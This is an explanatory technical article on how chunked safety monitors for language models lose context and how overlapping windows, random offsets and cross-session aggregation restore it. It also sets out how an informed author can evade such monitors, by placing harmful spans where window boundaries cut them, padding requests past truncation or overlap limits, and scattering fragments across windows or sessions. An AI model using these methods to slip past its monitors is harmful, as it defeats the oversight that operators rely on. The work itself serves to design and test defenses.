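# Defenses that carry state across chunks: overlapping windows, randomized boundaries and aggregate monitors

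## How reading in pieces hides what the whole would show

Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, usually also run a monitor. This is a classifier or another language model that scores users' messages and the model's outputs and actions for harm. When the material is long, the monitor often processes it in pieces. Engineers call these pieces chunks, or windows if neighboring pieces may overlap, and call the point where one piece ends and the next begins a boundary. A stateless monitor scores each piece without any information from the others. State is anything a monitor keeps from earlier pieces and uses to score a later one.

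A document can be harmful as a whole even when none of its pieces looks harmful, and someone who knows where the pieces end can write one to exploit this. Defenses restore some of the context lost by reading in pieces. Some overlap the windows or randomize the boundaries. Some keep a memory of suspicious passages or compare pieces with one another. Others give everything to a single monitor or collect evidence across sessions and accounts.

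### Why overseers split long inputs

The simplest reason for reading in pieces is that many monitors cannot take in much text at once. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) in one pass, a limit called its context window. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) catalogs 90 models with windows from 512 tokens to 10 million. Monitors often have short windows because a filter that reads all traffic has to be cheap and fast. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of open classifiers for detecting attempts to hijack a model, has a window of 512 tokens, and Meta's documentation recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

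Reading a long input in one pass can be worse than splitting it. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard whose default text encoder drops everything after the first 256 tokens. In one test, each input began with a reference passage, followed by the question and answer that the guard had to check. The limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in every longer one. A wide window doesn't fully solve the problem, because longer inputs take more computation to read and guards tend to miss harmful text that makes up only a small share of the input (dilution).

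People have an even narrower window, since a reviewer can check a page carefully but needs days to check a book. Researchers who wanted humans to supervise AI systems on very large tasks therefore proposed dividing the task until each part is small enough for a person to judge, then combining the answers. The best-known early trial of this idea is OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which used versions of GPT-3 with a 2,048-token window to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized batches of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on until one summary remained.

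Human labelers trained the model by writing or comparing summaries for single steps of this tree. A labeler took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as one small task. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) also notes that the method lets a person trace a claim in the final summary back to its source passage and works on books of any length.

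Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had in front of it, never against the book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reading in pieces loses information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A detail in a mystery novel may turn out to matter only two hundred pages later. Love or resentment may build slowly through details too slight for any chapter summary to include. The system carried some state, since the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The errors happened anyway, and without anyone trying to hide anything. Different chunk boundaries also produced significantly different summaries, even with the model's own randomness turned off.

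### Sixty-four windows and one verdict

A monitor that reads text in pieces needs a rule for combining many verdicts into one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested safety classifiers on texts of up to 32,768 words and, to counter dilution, cut the texts into non-overlapping windows of 64 to 512 words. The running example here is a 32,768-word text cut into 512-word windows, which gives 64 windows with 63 boundaries between them.

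Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts by the OR rule, which flags the whole input if any one window is flagged. If f₁ is 1 when the monitor flags the first window and 0 when it passes it, and so on through f₆₄, the verdict on the document is

F = max(f₁, f₂, …, f₆₄).

The rule works well when the harmful passage fits inside one window, because the monitor then reads it with little other text around it. But if the monitor is stateless and always gives the same window the same verdict, shuffling the 64 windows doesn't change F. Harm that lies in how two windows relate to each other therefore cannot change the verdict.

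A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, so the usual practice is to fix a tolerable false-positive rate and compare recall at that rate. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) allowed monitors to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, and tested them on conversations in which a user had divided a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests to an AI agent. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations. The same model caught 94% when it rated the same actions but was given the whole conversation up to that point. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in this test, so the gap on real traffic may be different. A stateless monitor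 is still clearly useful, because many harmful projects contain at least one step that looks bad by itself.

### A text in which every piece passes

Suppose a family prints a long newsletter, and a monitor has to flag any issue from which Ana could learn about her surprise party. On page two, a cousin writes that the boathouse is free for the family on Saturday evening. A note on page nine says that Ana turns forty on Saturday. Page fifteen has a request to park behind the mill, "so she won't see the cars". Read separately, these are a booking, a birthday and a parking notice about an unnamed woman, but anyone who reads all three knows about the party.

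A more capable stateless monitor would do no better here, because the information it needs is outside the window. A stricter one could catch the newsletter only by flagging every booking and birthday, which would produce too many false positives for the monitor to be usable.

The same loss appears on harmless material. Nautiyal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questions about documents, giving it either the whole document or one chunk at a time and keeping the first answer that any chunk produced. When a single passage held the answer, the two methods scored about the same. On one set of questions, 35.0% of answers were exactly right with the whole document and 36.0% with chunks; on another, the figures were 57.0% and 59.0%. On questions that required combining evidence from separate passages, the whole document scored 55.1% and 256-token chunks scored 34.6%.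 Part of that drop surely comes from the rule for combining answers, which picks one chunk's answer and, like the OR rule, has no way to join two.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of error. A model makes more mistakes as its input grows, and splitting the input reduces these. But splitting also loses the dependencies between chunks, and merging the partial results introduces other mistakes. On texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting helped with summaries, open questions and finding a number in a list. It hurt when the task was to name a masked character from a dialogue script, where the clues were spread throughout the text.

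How much a merge can recover depends on what each chunk passes on. Under the OR rule, each window passes on a single bit. Xu and colleagues use the task of finding the second-smallest number in a list. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 9 and 14 and the other contains 5, 20 and 31. If each chunk passes on only its own second-smallest number, the merge receives 9 and 20 and cannot recover the right answer, 5. If each passes on its two smallest, the merge receives 3, 9, 5 and 20 and can find it.

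### Cut spans, scattered fragments, separate sessions

"Splitting hides harm" describes three situations that need different defenses, and much confusion comes from assuming that a defense for one works for all three.

In the simplest case, a boundary cuts a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of text that shows harm when read in one piece. If the newsletter had said "everyone will hide in the boathouse and jump out when Ana comes through the door", a cut after "when" would leave one chunk describing a prank and the next describing a woman entering a room. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model had to decide whether a film character visited a café more than three times, and it noted one café scene in each of five chunks. One visit ran across the boundary between the first two chunks. The model merged those two notes and counted four visits,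 which it could do only because it had kept both. Records of AI agents at work have natural breaks where similar cuts can fall. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) points out that naive chunking separates an agent's action from the observation that followed it. A cut span can be repaired locally, by ensuring that some window contains the whole span.

The newsletter as first described poses a different problem. Its sentences are fragments, which are separated passages that show harm only when read together. They are several pages apart, so no 512-word window can hold them all, wherever it is placed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who scattered a request through a longer text and so evaded real classifiers that saw only the input or only the output. Catching fragments requires memory across windows,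 a comparison between windows, or a monitor that reads the entire input.

Even that last monitor fails if the fragments never share an input, as when three relatives each send one sentence to the same print shop on different days. Splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look acceptable alone is called a decomposition attack, and it can take place within one conversation or across many. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues from the cross-conversation version that misuse detection requires state, because standard monitors treat each conversation in isolation. *Magnet* (2026) compared attacks delivered in one message, over several turns of one session, and over several sessions. Among the attempts that failed, outright refusals became less common as the delivery spread out. The effect on success varied a lot by model, and for some models splitting made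 no meaningful difference.

Linkage, the ability to tell that several requests or sessions serve the same actor, distinguishes the cross-session case. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the requests a service can connect to one another from the requests whose answers reach one person. These two groupings can differ because people can combine answers somewhere the service never sees, so even a complete record of requests does not by itself show which ones belong together.

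### Cuts by accident and cuts by design

Window boundaries also split spans in ordinary text by accident, but the risk is modest. In the running example, a randomly placed 50-word span is cut only if it starts in the last 49 of a window's 512 positions, a chance of about 9.6%. Many of those cuts do little damage because one side keeps most of the span. The chance that neither side keeps at least 40 of the 50 words is 29 in 512, or under 6%.

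An author who knows the boundaries can arrange the text so that the cut falls at the most damaging point every time. Recall averaged over random positions is therefore almost no guide to how often the classifier would catch that author. The boundaries are often easy to find out. Meta publishes the window length of its classifier, and when windows have a fixed length and start from the top of the document, anyone who knows the length can calculate every boundary.

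Scattered fragments depend much less on knowing where the boundaries fall. The newsletter's sentences are pages apart, so they stay in separate windows wherever the cuts are made. Hiding or moving the boundaries therefore helps against spans that are split by a cut, but does almost nothing against fragments that are far apart or in separate sessions.

### Four questions for any defense

A defense might guarantee that every span up to some length appears whole in at least one window. Many defenses offer only a better chance of detection, which may be enough, but a builder should know which of the two a defense provides and for which of these cases.

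Without overlap, a monitor covers the 64 windows by reading 32,768 words once. Most defenses require more reading, more storage, or a longer wait before the user gets an answer. False positives are another drawback, because they affect people who did nothing wrong.

A defense that works only while the split points stay secret needs a plan for when they leak.

Useful evaluations of a monitor report both its recall and its false-positive rate, and state whether the harmful text was placed at random or where an informed adversary would have put it. Results from question answering or summarization show how information gets lost between chunks, but they do not measure a monitor's recall against someone trying to evade it.

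## Choosing the window length and the overlap

The builder of a monitor that reads long inputs in pieces must first choose two numbers. The window length, w, is how much text the monitor reads at once. The stride, s, is the distance between the starts of neighboring windows, so neighboring windows overlap by w − s. A longer window is more likely to contain a whole harmful passage, but it also includes more harmless text around that passage, which makes many open safety classifiers (often called guards) perform worse.

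### Guards that lose a passage in a longer text

To measure how badly, Chen and colleagues took passages labeled harmful or harmless in 17 existing safety benchmarks and embedded each in English Wikipedia text, for a total length of one of eight values between 256 and 32,768 words. To keep the filler neutral, they discarded any stretch of Wikipedia that at least one guard in a panel flagged. They placed the labeled passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. This produced 17,600 texts with a harmful passage and 12,800 with a harmless one.

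The test covered 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose modes, giving 15 sets of results. Average recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768, and had already dropped 12 points by 1,024 words. Average accuracy on harmless texts fell by only 1.3 points, so for most guards the main effect of longer texts was more missed harm.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
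|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

The differences between guards matter more to a builder than the average. Going from 256 words at a time to 4,096 would lower PolyGuard's recall by about 5 points and WildGuard's by 73. At the longest setting, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not interpretable answers, and the test counted them as errors. A window length that works for one guard can therefore greatly reduce another's recall. Tests on short benchmark prompts don't reveal this problem, since the two guards are only about 5 points apart at 256 words.

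### Dilution and sheer length

Adding filler lengthens the text and shrinks the harmful share, and either could explain the loss in recall. Chen and colleagues separated the two with a second set of texts, which they filled entirely with repetitions of the harmful passage. Recall on these texts fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, while recall on the texts with filler fell from 76.0% to 25.1% over the same range. Length alone seems to account for about 18 points of the loss, and dilution for most of the rest. The control may understate the effect of length somewhat, because repeating the passage hundreds of times gives the guard more chances to detect it.

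Sorting the filler texts by the share that was harmful shows the same pattern. The guards caught 73.7% of cases when the harmful passage made up at least half of a user's prompt, but only 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. When the harmful passage was in a model's response, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%.

Measurements inside six of the guards suggest why. A language model divides a fixed amount of attention across the text when it forms a verdict. The share that went to the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Chen and colleagues then hid the filler from these guards, leaving only the harmful passage visible, and recall on texts of 8,192 words or more rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards flagged only 24.0%. Shortening the text therefore helps only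 if it still contains the harmful part.

The position of the passage and the topic of the filler have smaller effects. Guards detected a passage more often at either end of a text than in the middle, by as much as 31 points for user prompts of 16,384 words. Filler on the same topic as the passage made detection slightly easier than random filler did. Recall for the six guards also fell when the filler came from sources other than Wikipedia, by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

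### What shorter windows recover

If dilution is the main problem, splitting the text into windows should fix much of it. Chen and colleagues' version, Chunked Detection, uses the non-overlapping windows and OR rule described earlier. Their main metric is F1, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) on a scale from 0 to 100.

On 32,768-word texts, six guards averaged an F1 of 40.2 when they read the whole text at once, and 76.1, 77.4, 78.1 and 77.5 when they read it in windows of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. Splitting clearly helps at this length, and the choice among the four window lengths barely affects the score. But shorter windows mean more windows and so more false alarms, which is a reason to prefer longer ones. On 256-word texts, the guards scored slightly better reading the whole text than with any window setting.

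Windows of 64 words do surprisingly well. The average prompt in several of the source benchmarks is more than 90 words long, so these windows must have split many harmful passages into two or three pieces. The guards evidently detected the harm in many of those pieces.

In the version Chen and colleagues propose for real use, the guard first reads the whole input. If the guard passes it, the system uses a lookup table to choose a window length based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response, and the guard reads the text again in windows. On five test sets, this raised the average score of the six guards from 61.8 to 83.6. A single fixed window setting raised it to 82.2, so most builders could skip the lookup table.

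The guards that dilution hurt most gained the most. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron guards gained 40 points each, and PolyGuard did not gain at all. Two of the five test sets contain only attacks. On prompts that contain many examples of harmful exchanges before the real request, recall rose from 73.6% to 100%, but almost any window of such a prompt contains something to flag. The set that hides one harmful request in a long harmless text is a better match for the problem here, and recall on it rose from 65.0% to 81.3%.

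This system processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for inputs of 256 words, and 2.94 times as many for inputs of 32,768 words. In the longer case, the first pass over the whole text accounts for one reading, and the non-overlapping windows account for at most one more. The rest presumably comes from the instructions that a guard rereads with each window.

Chen and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the text whole and strengthens the few parts of the guard's attention that pick out harmful passages. It raised the average by 12.6 points and used at most 1.76 times the tokens. Unlike windowing, it needs access to the guard's internals, so it works only with open models and not with guards reached through an interface.

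A second comparison measures how often hateful passages get past a guard. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to translate 94 such passages, with a guard screening each request. In one condition the passage came alone. In the others it was the second of four pieces, and the other three were news texts of 250 to 350 words. The guard read this input either whole or in chunks of up to 300 words. The table gives the share of passages for which the open model Qwen3 still produced a harmful translation. Qwen3 seldom refuses to translate, so these figures are close to the guards' miss rates.

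| Guard | Passage alone | Among news texts, read whole | Among news texts, read in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Llama Guard 2 missed none of 94 harmful passages on their own, but missed 92 when about a thousand words of news came before them. Splitting the input into chunks reduced the misses to 16. Chunk boundaries may have caused some of these, since the news text was roughly one chunk long and a boundary could easily fall inside the harmful passage that followed. Chu and colleagues do not separate the passages that were cut by a boundary from those that the guard received whole and still missed. They also ran no harmless inputs in this test, so it gives no false-positive rate.

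### When the text is a conversation

For chat monitors the natural unit is the turn, and builders must choose how many turns the monitor reads together. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) varied this number for the detector GradSafe in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. GradSafe computes how a model's parameters would have to change for the model to answer a prompt with "Sure", and compares the direction of that change with the direction typical of known harmful prompts. Sheta and colleagues scored every run of one, two, three or more consecutive user turns and gave the conversation its highest score, which amounts to an OR rule with a stride of one turn.

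They tested the detector on 537 conversations in which people had talked a model into misbehaving over several turns, and on 2,000 real chatbot conversations with a similar number of turns. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the detector scored 0.81 on single turns, 0.76 on three turns, and 0.74 on both seven turns and the full history. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 51% of the attacks using single turns and 32% using the full history. Short windows still did better in conversations of seven or more user turns, where one might expect the history to be most useful.

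With Qwen2.5 as the underlying model, the order reversed. The full history did best at 0.59 and single turns scored 0.56, though neither is much better than guessing. The language-model monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested, described in the previous section, also caught more attacks when it had the whole conversation. That monitor could reason about earlier turns, whereas GradSafe reduces everything it reads to one direction, which unrelated turns distort. More context seems to help a monitor that can connect the parts and to hurt one that effectively averages them. Builders need to test several lengths on their own traffic to find out which kind they have.

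### The overlap guarantee

A good window length limits dilution but doesn't prevent cuts. Overlap addresses cuts, and can provide guaranteed protection rather than protection only on average.

Number the words of a document from 0 and let the windows start at words 0, s, 2s and so on, with the last one reaching the end of the text. Take a span of L words that starts anywhere, and consider the last window that starts at or before the first word of the span. That window starts at most s − 1 words earlier, because otherwise the next window would also have started by then. At most s − 1 of its w words therefore come before the span, which leaves room for at least w − s + 1. So every span lies wholly inside some window if

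L ≤ w − s + 1.

The guarantee covers any span up to one word longer than the overlap. It doesn't cover longer spans, because a span of w − s + 2 words can start on the last word before a new window and end on the first word after the previous window.

In the running example, a 32,768-word text is cut into 512-word windows. Without overlap, the stride is also 512 and the formula gives L ≤ 1, so any two neighboring words can end up in different windows. With a stride of 256, every span of up to 257 words appears whole in at least one window. That includes the 50-word span from the previous section, which a randomly placed cut would split about 9.6% of the time.

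The text now takes 127 windows instead of 64. The monitor reads 127 × 512 = 65,024 words, or 1.98 times the length of the document. For long texts this ratio is close to w/s. Smaller strides extend the guarantee, at a rapidly rising price:

| Stride (512-word windows) | Longest span always held whole | Windows | Words read, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 word | 64 | 1.00× |
| 384 | 129 words | 85 | 1.33× |
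| 256 | 257 words | 127 | 1.98× |
| 128 | 385 words | 253 | 3.95× |
| 64 | 449 words | 505 | 7.89× |
| 1 | 512 words | 32,257 | 504× |

The number of times the guard must read the text depends on the length of the guaranteed span relative to the window. Guaranteeing spans half as long as the window takes about two readings, three quarters as long takes four, and seven eighths as long takes eight. Lengthening the window therefore achieves a given guarantee with less reading than shortening the stride. Windows of 1,024 words with a stride of 768 also hold every 257-word span, with 1.33 readings instead of 1.98. But the span then fills only a quarter of its window instead of half, so the longer window is worthwhile only for a guard that tolerates dilution. In the figures above, PolyGuard loses under 3 points of recall between 256 and 1,024 words, while Llama Guard 3 loses 28.

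If the guard needs p words of instructions with each window, it reads roughly (w + p)/s times as many words as the text contains. With 200 words of instructions, that is about 2.8 times for 512-word windows with a stride of 256, and more than 8 times for 64-word windows with a stride of 32. Very short windows therefore add a lot of reading, even though each one is quick to read. The guard can process the windows in parallel, so the extra reading need not make the user wait much longer if enough hardware is free.

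Overlap still helps with spans longer than the guarantee. With 512-word windows and no overlap, the worst cut splits a 400-word span into two pieces of 200 words. With a stride of 256, at least one window always contains 328 or more of the 400 words. A monitor will often recognize a passage from that much of it, but not always, and an author who knows where the windows fall can put the important words in the 72 that are left out.

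The formula also applies to turns. A three-turn window that moves one turn at a time covers every run of three consecutive turns. But the formula applies only to text that the windows run across, so if a system splits each message or file separately, the overlap does not protect a span that begins in one and ends in the next.

### Settings that builders use

Many deployed classifiers don't use overlapping windows, and some don't use windows at all. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt injection detectors as their developers' documentation describes. These detectors look for instructions that an outsider has planted in material an AI agent reads. Eleven truncate their input at 512 or 2,048 tokens, so they cannot detect an instruction that comes later. Three versions of Meta's Prompt Guard split long inputs into 512-token segments. Only one detector, Sheltron,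 uses overlapping windows.

Mozilla.ai's documentation describes another, *SusFactor*, the vendor 0DIN's classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks. It cuts long inputs into chunks of 510 tokens with a 50-token overlap and flags the whole input if any chunk is suspicious. The table adds the settings from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two open classifiers from the company Astroware AI. The last two columns follow from the formula and from w/s.

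| Classifier | Window | Stride | Longest span always held whole | Readings of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 512 tokens | 512 | 1 token | 1.00 |
| *SusFactor* | 510 tokens | 460 | 51 tokens | 1.11 |
| Sheltron | 1,024 tokens | 768 | 257 tokens | 1.33 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,024 tokens | 512 | 513 tokens | 2.00 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, longer windows | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 | 2,049 tokens | 2.00 |

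English text has roughly three words for every four tokens, so 51 tokens are about 38 words, 257 are about 190 and 513 are about 385. Whether that is enough depends on how long harmful passages are, and the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues drew on give some idea. Blunt harmful requests average 11 words in one collection and 26 in another, and a 50-token overlap covers most of these. Prompts written to get around a model's safety training average 121 words in the WildJailbreak collection, about three times what that overlap guarantees. Model responses in the WildGuardTest collection average 272 words, more than Sheltron's setting guarantees. A 50-token overlap seems meant to avoid cutting a sentence in half, and a builder who wants to keep whole requests within one window needs several times as much.

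Many languages, and text in unusual encodings, take more tokens per word than plain English, so an overlap of the same number of tokens covers fewer words. Builders who handle such text should calculate the guarantee for the worst case they expect.

### HaloGuard's sliding window

*HaloGuard 1.0* contains the fullest published case for overlapping windows. Its classifier reads a user's prompt before the main model does, and the developers trained it on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. For longer inputs, they propose overlapping windows, with a separate verdict on each and the OR rule to combine them. They reject truncation because an attacker can pad a prompt until the harmful part lies beyond the cutoff. The stride is a setting outside the model, so an operator can change it without retraining. An input of 10,000 tokens takes four passes with 4,096-token windows and a stride of 2,048. The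 developers intend overlapping windows mainly for background monitoring, where a delay does little harm.

The reasoning about truncation is sound and needs no experiment, since a classifier can't flag text it never receives. But the report also states that the background pass catches attacks that an ordinary pass misses, and no experiment in it tests this. It gives results on seven English prompt benchmarks and one multilingual benchmark, but doesn't compare the sliding window with truncation, non-overlapping windows, or other strides. The report also doesn't examine how well the classifier performs on a 4,096-token window, which is more than three times as long as anything in its training data. Given the results on dilution, good performance at that length can't be assumed.

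The report claims that the sliding window catches attacks that spread a harmful request over a long input so that each region looks safe by itself. This cannot be right in general, because a method that judges each window separately will pass them all if each one looks safe. Overlap can help only if the pieces are close enough to share a window and the classifier recognizes the harmful request they form together.

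None of the other projects measures how much recall overlap adds, either. Chen and colleagues tested windows without overlap, and Mozilla.ai's page on *SusFactor* has no benchmark results yet. The case for overlap rests on the arithmetic, which is certain but concerns only what a window contains.

### No need for secrecy

The inequality holds for every starting position, including one an adversary picks. An operator can publish the window length, the stride and the starting point of every window, and any span the guarantee covers will still appear whole in at least one window. Few defenses against deliberate evasion remain this effective after their details leak, which is the best reason to use overlap.

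Knowing the window boundaries can help an author when a passage is longer than the overlap guarantees to keep whole. With 512-word windows and a stride of 256, a 300-word passage fits whole into a window from 213 of every 256 starting positions, or 83%. An author who knows the boundaries can choose one of the other 17% instead of leaving the placement to chance. Random offsets are meant to prevent this. 0DIN does not publish the chunk size and stride of the hosted version of *SusFactor*, which can make a difference only for passages longer than its overlap guarantees to keep whole.

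Anyone who reads the published settings can work out how long a passage has to be to escape the guarantee. An attacker can lengthen a request by padding it with harmless sentences, so a builder should allow for spans much longer than the typical harmful passage.

### Whole passages that monitors still miss

Monitors often miss a harmful span even when a window contains it. When Chen and colleagues hid all the filler around the harmful passages, six guards still missed about 30% of them, and no choice of stride can recover those misses.

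The same windows can also give very different results on different material. Liu tested Sheltron, which uses overlapping windows, on two collections of data that AI agents receive from their tools. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95% of the planted instructions in one collection and 20% in the other. Liu attributes such differences to training, because detectors do well on text in the same form as their training examples.

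Besides human-written attacks, Sheta and colleagues tested 149 successful attacks by a program called Crescendo, which opens with an innocent question and escalates gradually. Half of these conversations had three user turns or fewer, so a three-turn window held at least half of the attacks whole. With such windows the detector scored 0.31, meaning it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. With single turns it scored 0.50. The harmful material tended to appear in the model's answers, which this detector does not read, and an overlap guarantee covers only the text that passes through the windows.

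A builder can estimate how useful overlap is for a particular monitor by testing the monitor on harmful spans that fit whole in one window, with harmless text filling the rest. If the monitor catches 70% of them, then ensuring that every span of that kind appears whole in some window can give a detection rate of at most about 70%.

### Fragments beyond the reach of a window

Overlap helps with scattered fragments only if one window can hold all of them. The formula therefore applies to the whole distance from the start of the first fragment to the end of the last. At 400 words a page, the three sentences that give away Ana's party span about 5,200 words. A 512-word window can't hold all three, even with a stride of one word, which would require 504 times as much reading.

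Windows of 11,000 words with a stride of 5,500 would hold all three sentences and take about twice the compute of a single reading. But the sentences total perhaps 50 words, less than 0.5% of such a window. When harmful passages made up that small a share of the text, the guards tested by Chen and colleagues caught only about a third of them, even though each passage was recognizably harmful on its own. Three innocuous sentences are surely harder to catch, because a monitor must first find them and then connect them.

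## Randomizing the boundaries and keeping them secret

An author who knows the window settings can write a passage slightly too long for the overlap to protect and place it where every window cuts it. With random boundaries, the author can't predict where the cuts will fall, so they can't choose a position that guarantees this.

### A fresh offset for each input

After receiving the complete text, the monitor draws an offset r uniformly at random from the whole numbers between 1 and the window length w. It cuts the text after word r and then every w words until the end. In the running example of a 32,768-word text and 512-word windows, this gives 65 chunks instead of 64, unless r is 512. The monitor scores each chunk and combines the verdicts by the OR rule. If the budget allows, it draws a second offset independently, repeats the process and flags the input if either pass flags it.

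A monitor has to draw its random offset after the text is final. Some monitors read a chat or an agent's session as it unfolds and intervene at the end of a window, so the author can tell from the timing where that window ended. These monitors should draw a new offset each time they reread the accumulated text. Outsiders also must not be able to reproduce the offset, as they might if it were computed from a time stamp or from the text by a public formula.

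A span of L words has L − 1 gaps between its words, and a cut in any of them splits it. Each gap has a 1 in w chance of receiving a cut, and cuts are w words apart, so a span no longer than the window can receive at most one. The chances therefore add up:

P(cut) = (L − 1)/w.

If 512-word windows start at a random offset, a boundary cuts a given 100-word span with probability 99/512, or 19.3%. Two independent passes both cut the span with probability 0.193², or 3.7%, and three passes all cut it with probability 0.7%. A fixed grid also cuts 19.3% of 100-word spans if they start at random places, but with a random offset the figure holds for every starting place, including one that an adversary picked.

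The 3.7% is the chance that no window holds the whole span. The monitor's miss rate is a different quantity, because monitors detect some split spans and miss some whole ones.

### Random passes against overlap at the same cost

Two non-overlapping passes with random boundaries use 130 windows, and one pass with half-overlapping windows (a stride of 256) uses 127. The comparison is fair because both methods cover the text about twice and have about as many chances of a false alarm. Overlap is better for the 100-word span because it always keeps the span whole, whereas the span is split in both random passes about one time in 27.

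A 400-word span is too long for the overlap guarantee. Half-overlapping windows contain the whole span from 113 of every 256 starting positions, or 44%. An author who knows the grid will choose one of the other 143, which reduces the chance to zero. Shifting the entire grid by one random offset restores the 44% chance wherever the span starts. Two non-overlapping passes with independent random offsets keep the span whole in at least one pass with probability 1 − (399/512)², or 39%.

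The table gives the chance that at least one window holds the span whole when the author picks the worst position.

| Span | Half-overlap, known grid | Half-overlap, random offset | Two independent random passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 257 words | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 300 words | 0% | 83% | 66% |
| 400 words | 0% | 44% | 39% |
| 500 words | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 600 words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

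Independent passes are never more likely to keep the span whole than the same number of evenly spaced passes. A single random pass keeps it whole with probability q = (w − L + 1)/w. Two passes whose boundaries lie exactly half a window apart do so with probability 2q, or with certainty once 2q reaches 1. Two independent passes do so with probability only 2q − q², because sometimes both keep the span whole and the second success adds nothing.

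*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a group of monitors that run timed checks. For a fixed number of checks, evidence accumulates at the same average rate whether the monitors check together, in even rotation or at random times. The schedule affects only the longest gap without a check and how predictable the checks are. The paper recommends rotating the monitors evenly and shifting each check randomly within its own time slot, which limits the longest gap to twice the average.

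Copying that recommendation for text would be a mistake. If each half-overlapping window moved separately within its 256-word slot, two neighboring windows could start 511 words apart, and the guaranteed span would shrink from 257 words to 2. Shifting the whole grid by one random offset makes the boundaries just as hard to predict in advance and keeps the 257-word guarantee.

The shared offset also reduces how much text is missing when a boundary splits the passage. Averaged over all offsets, the best half-overlapping window lacks about 20 of the 400 words, compared with 72 in the worst case, and the author can't choose which words are missing.

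Randomness therefore adds nothing for spans that the overlap already covers or that are longer than a window. Between those lengths, it raises the chance that one window contains the whole span from zero to (w − L + 1)/s, where s is the stride. It requires only one random number and at most one extra window, so a builder who already uses overlap has little reason to leave it out. For a builder who can run only two readings and has to choose, overlap is the better first choice.

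Operators can also randomize the window length, but this is less attractive than randomizing the offset. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for instructions planted in long documents, tested detectors on segments of several sizes and found that none balanced misses and false alarms well across those sizes. A random length would sometimes be one at which the operator's detector does badly, whereas a random offset lets the operator keep the length that works best.

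### Evidence from other kinds of input

These figures are all calculated. No published experiment appears to have tested random chunk boundaries in a monitor for language models, so it is unknown how much recall random boundaries add against an informed author. The closest measurements come from research on sensors and video.

*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) deals with event cameras, which report brightness changes as they happen instead of recording full frames. Software sums these events over fixed time windows, so a disturbance that rises and falls exactly in step with the windows cancels out in each one and disappears, much as a span can disappear between chunks. The paper's remedy is to vary the window widths at random.

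This worked only when the detector used the actual widths. The paper's score is the chance that a detector rates a disturbed recording above a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. A detector that used the widths scored 0.97 with moderate variation and 0.999 with more, while one that ignored them stayed at 0.49 to 0.50 however much they varied. A text monitor uses its random boundaries automatically, since it reads the chunks as they were cut. But if a later stage combines scores from several passes, the system should record which offset produced each score.

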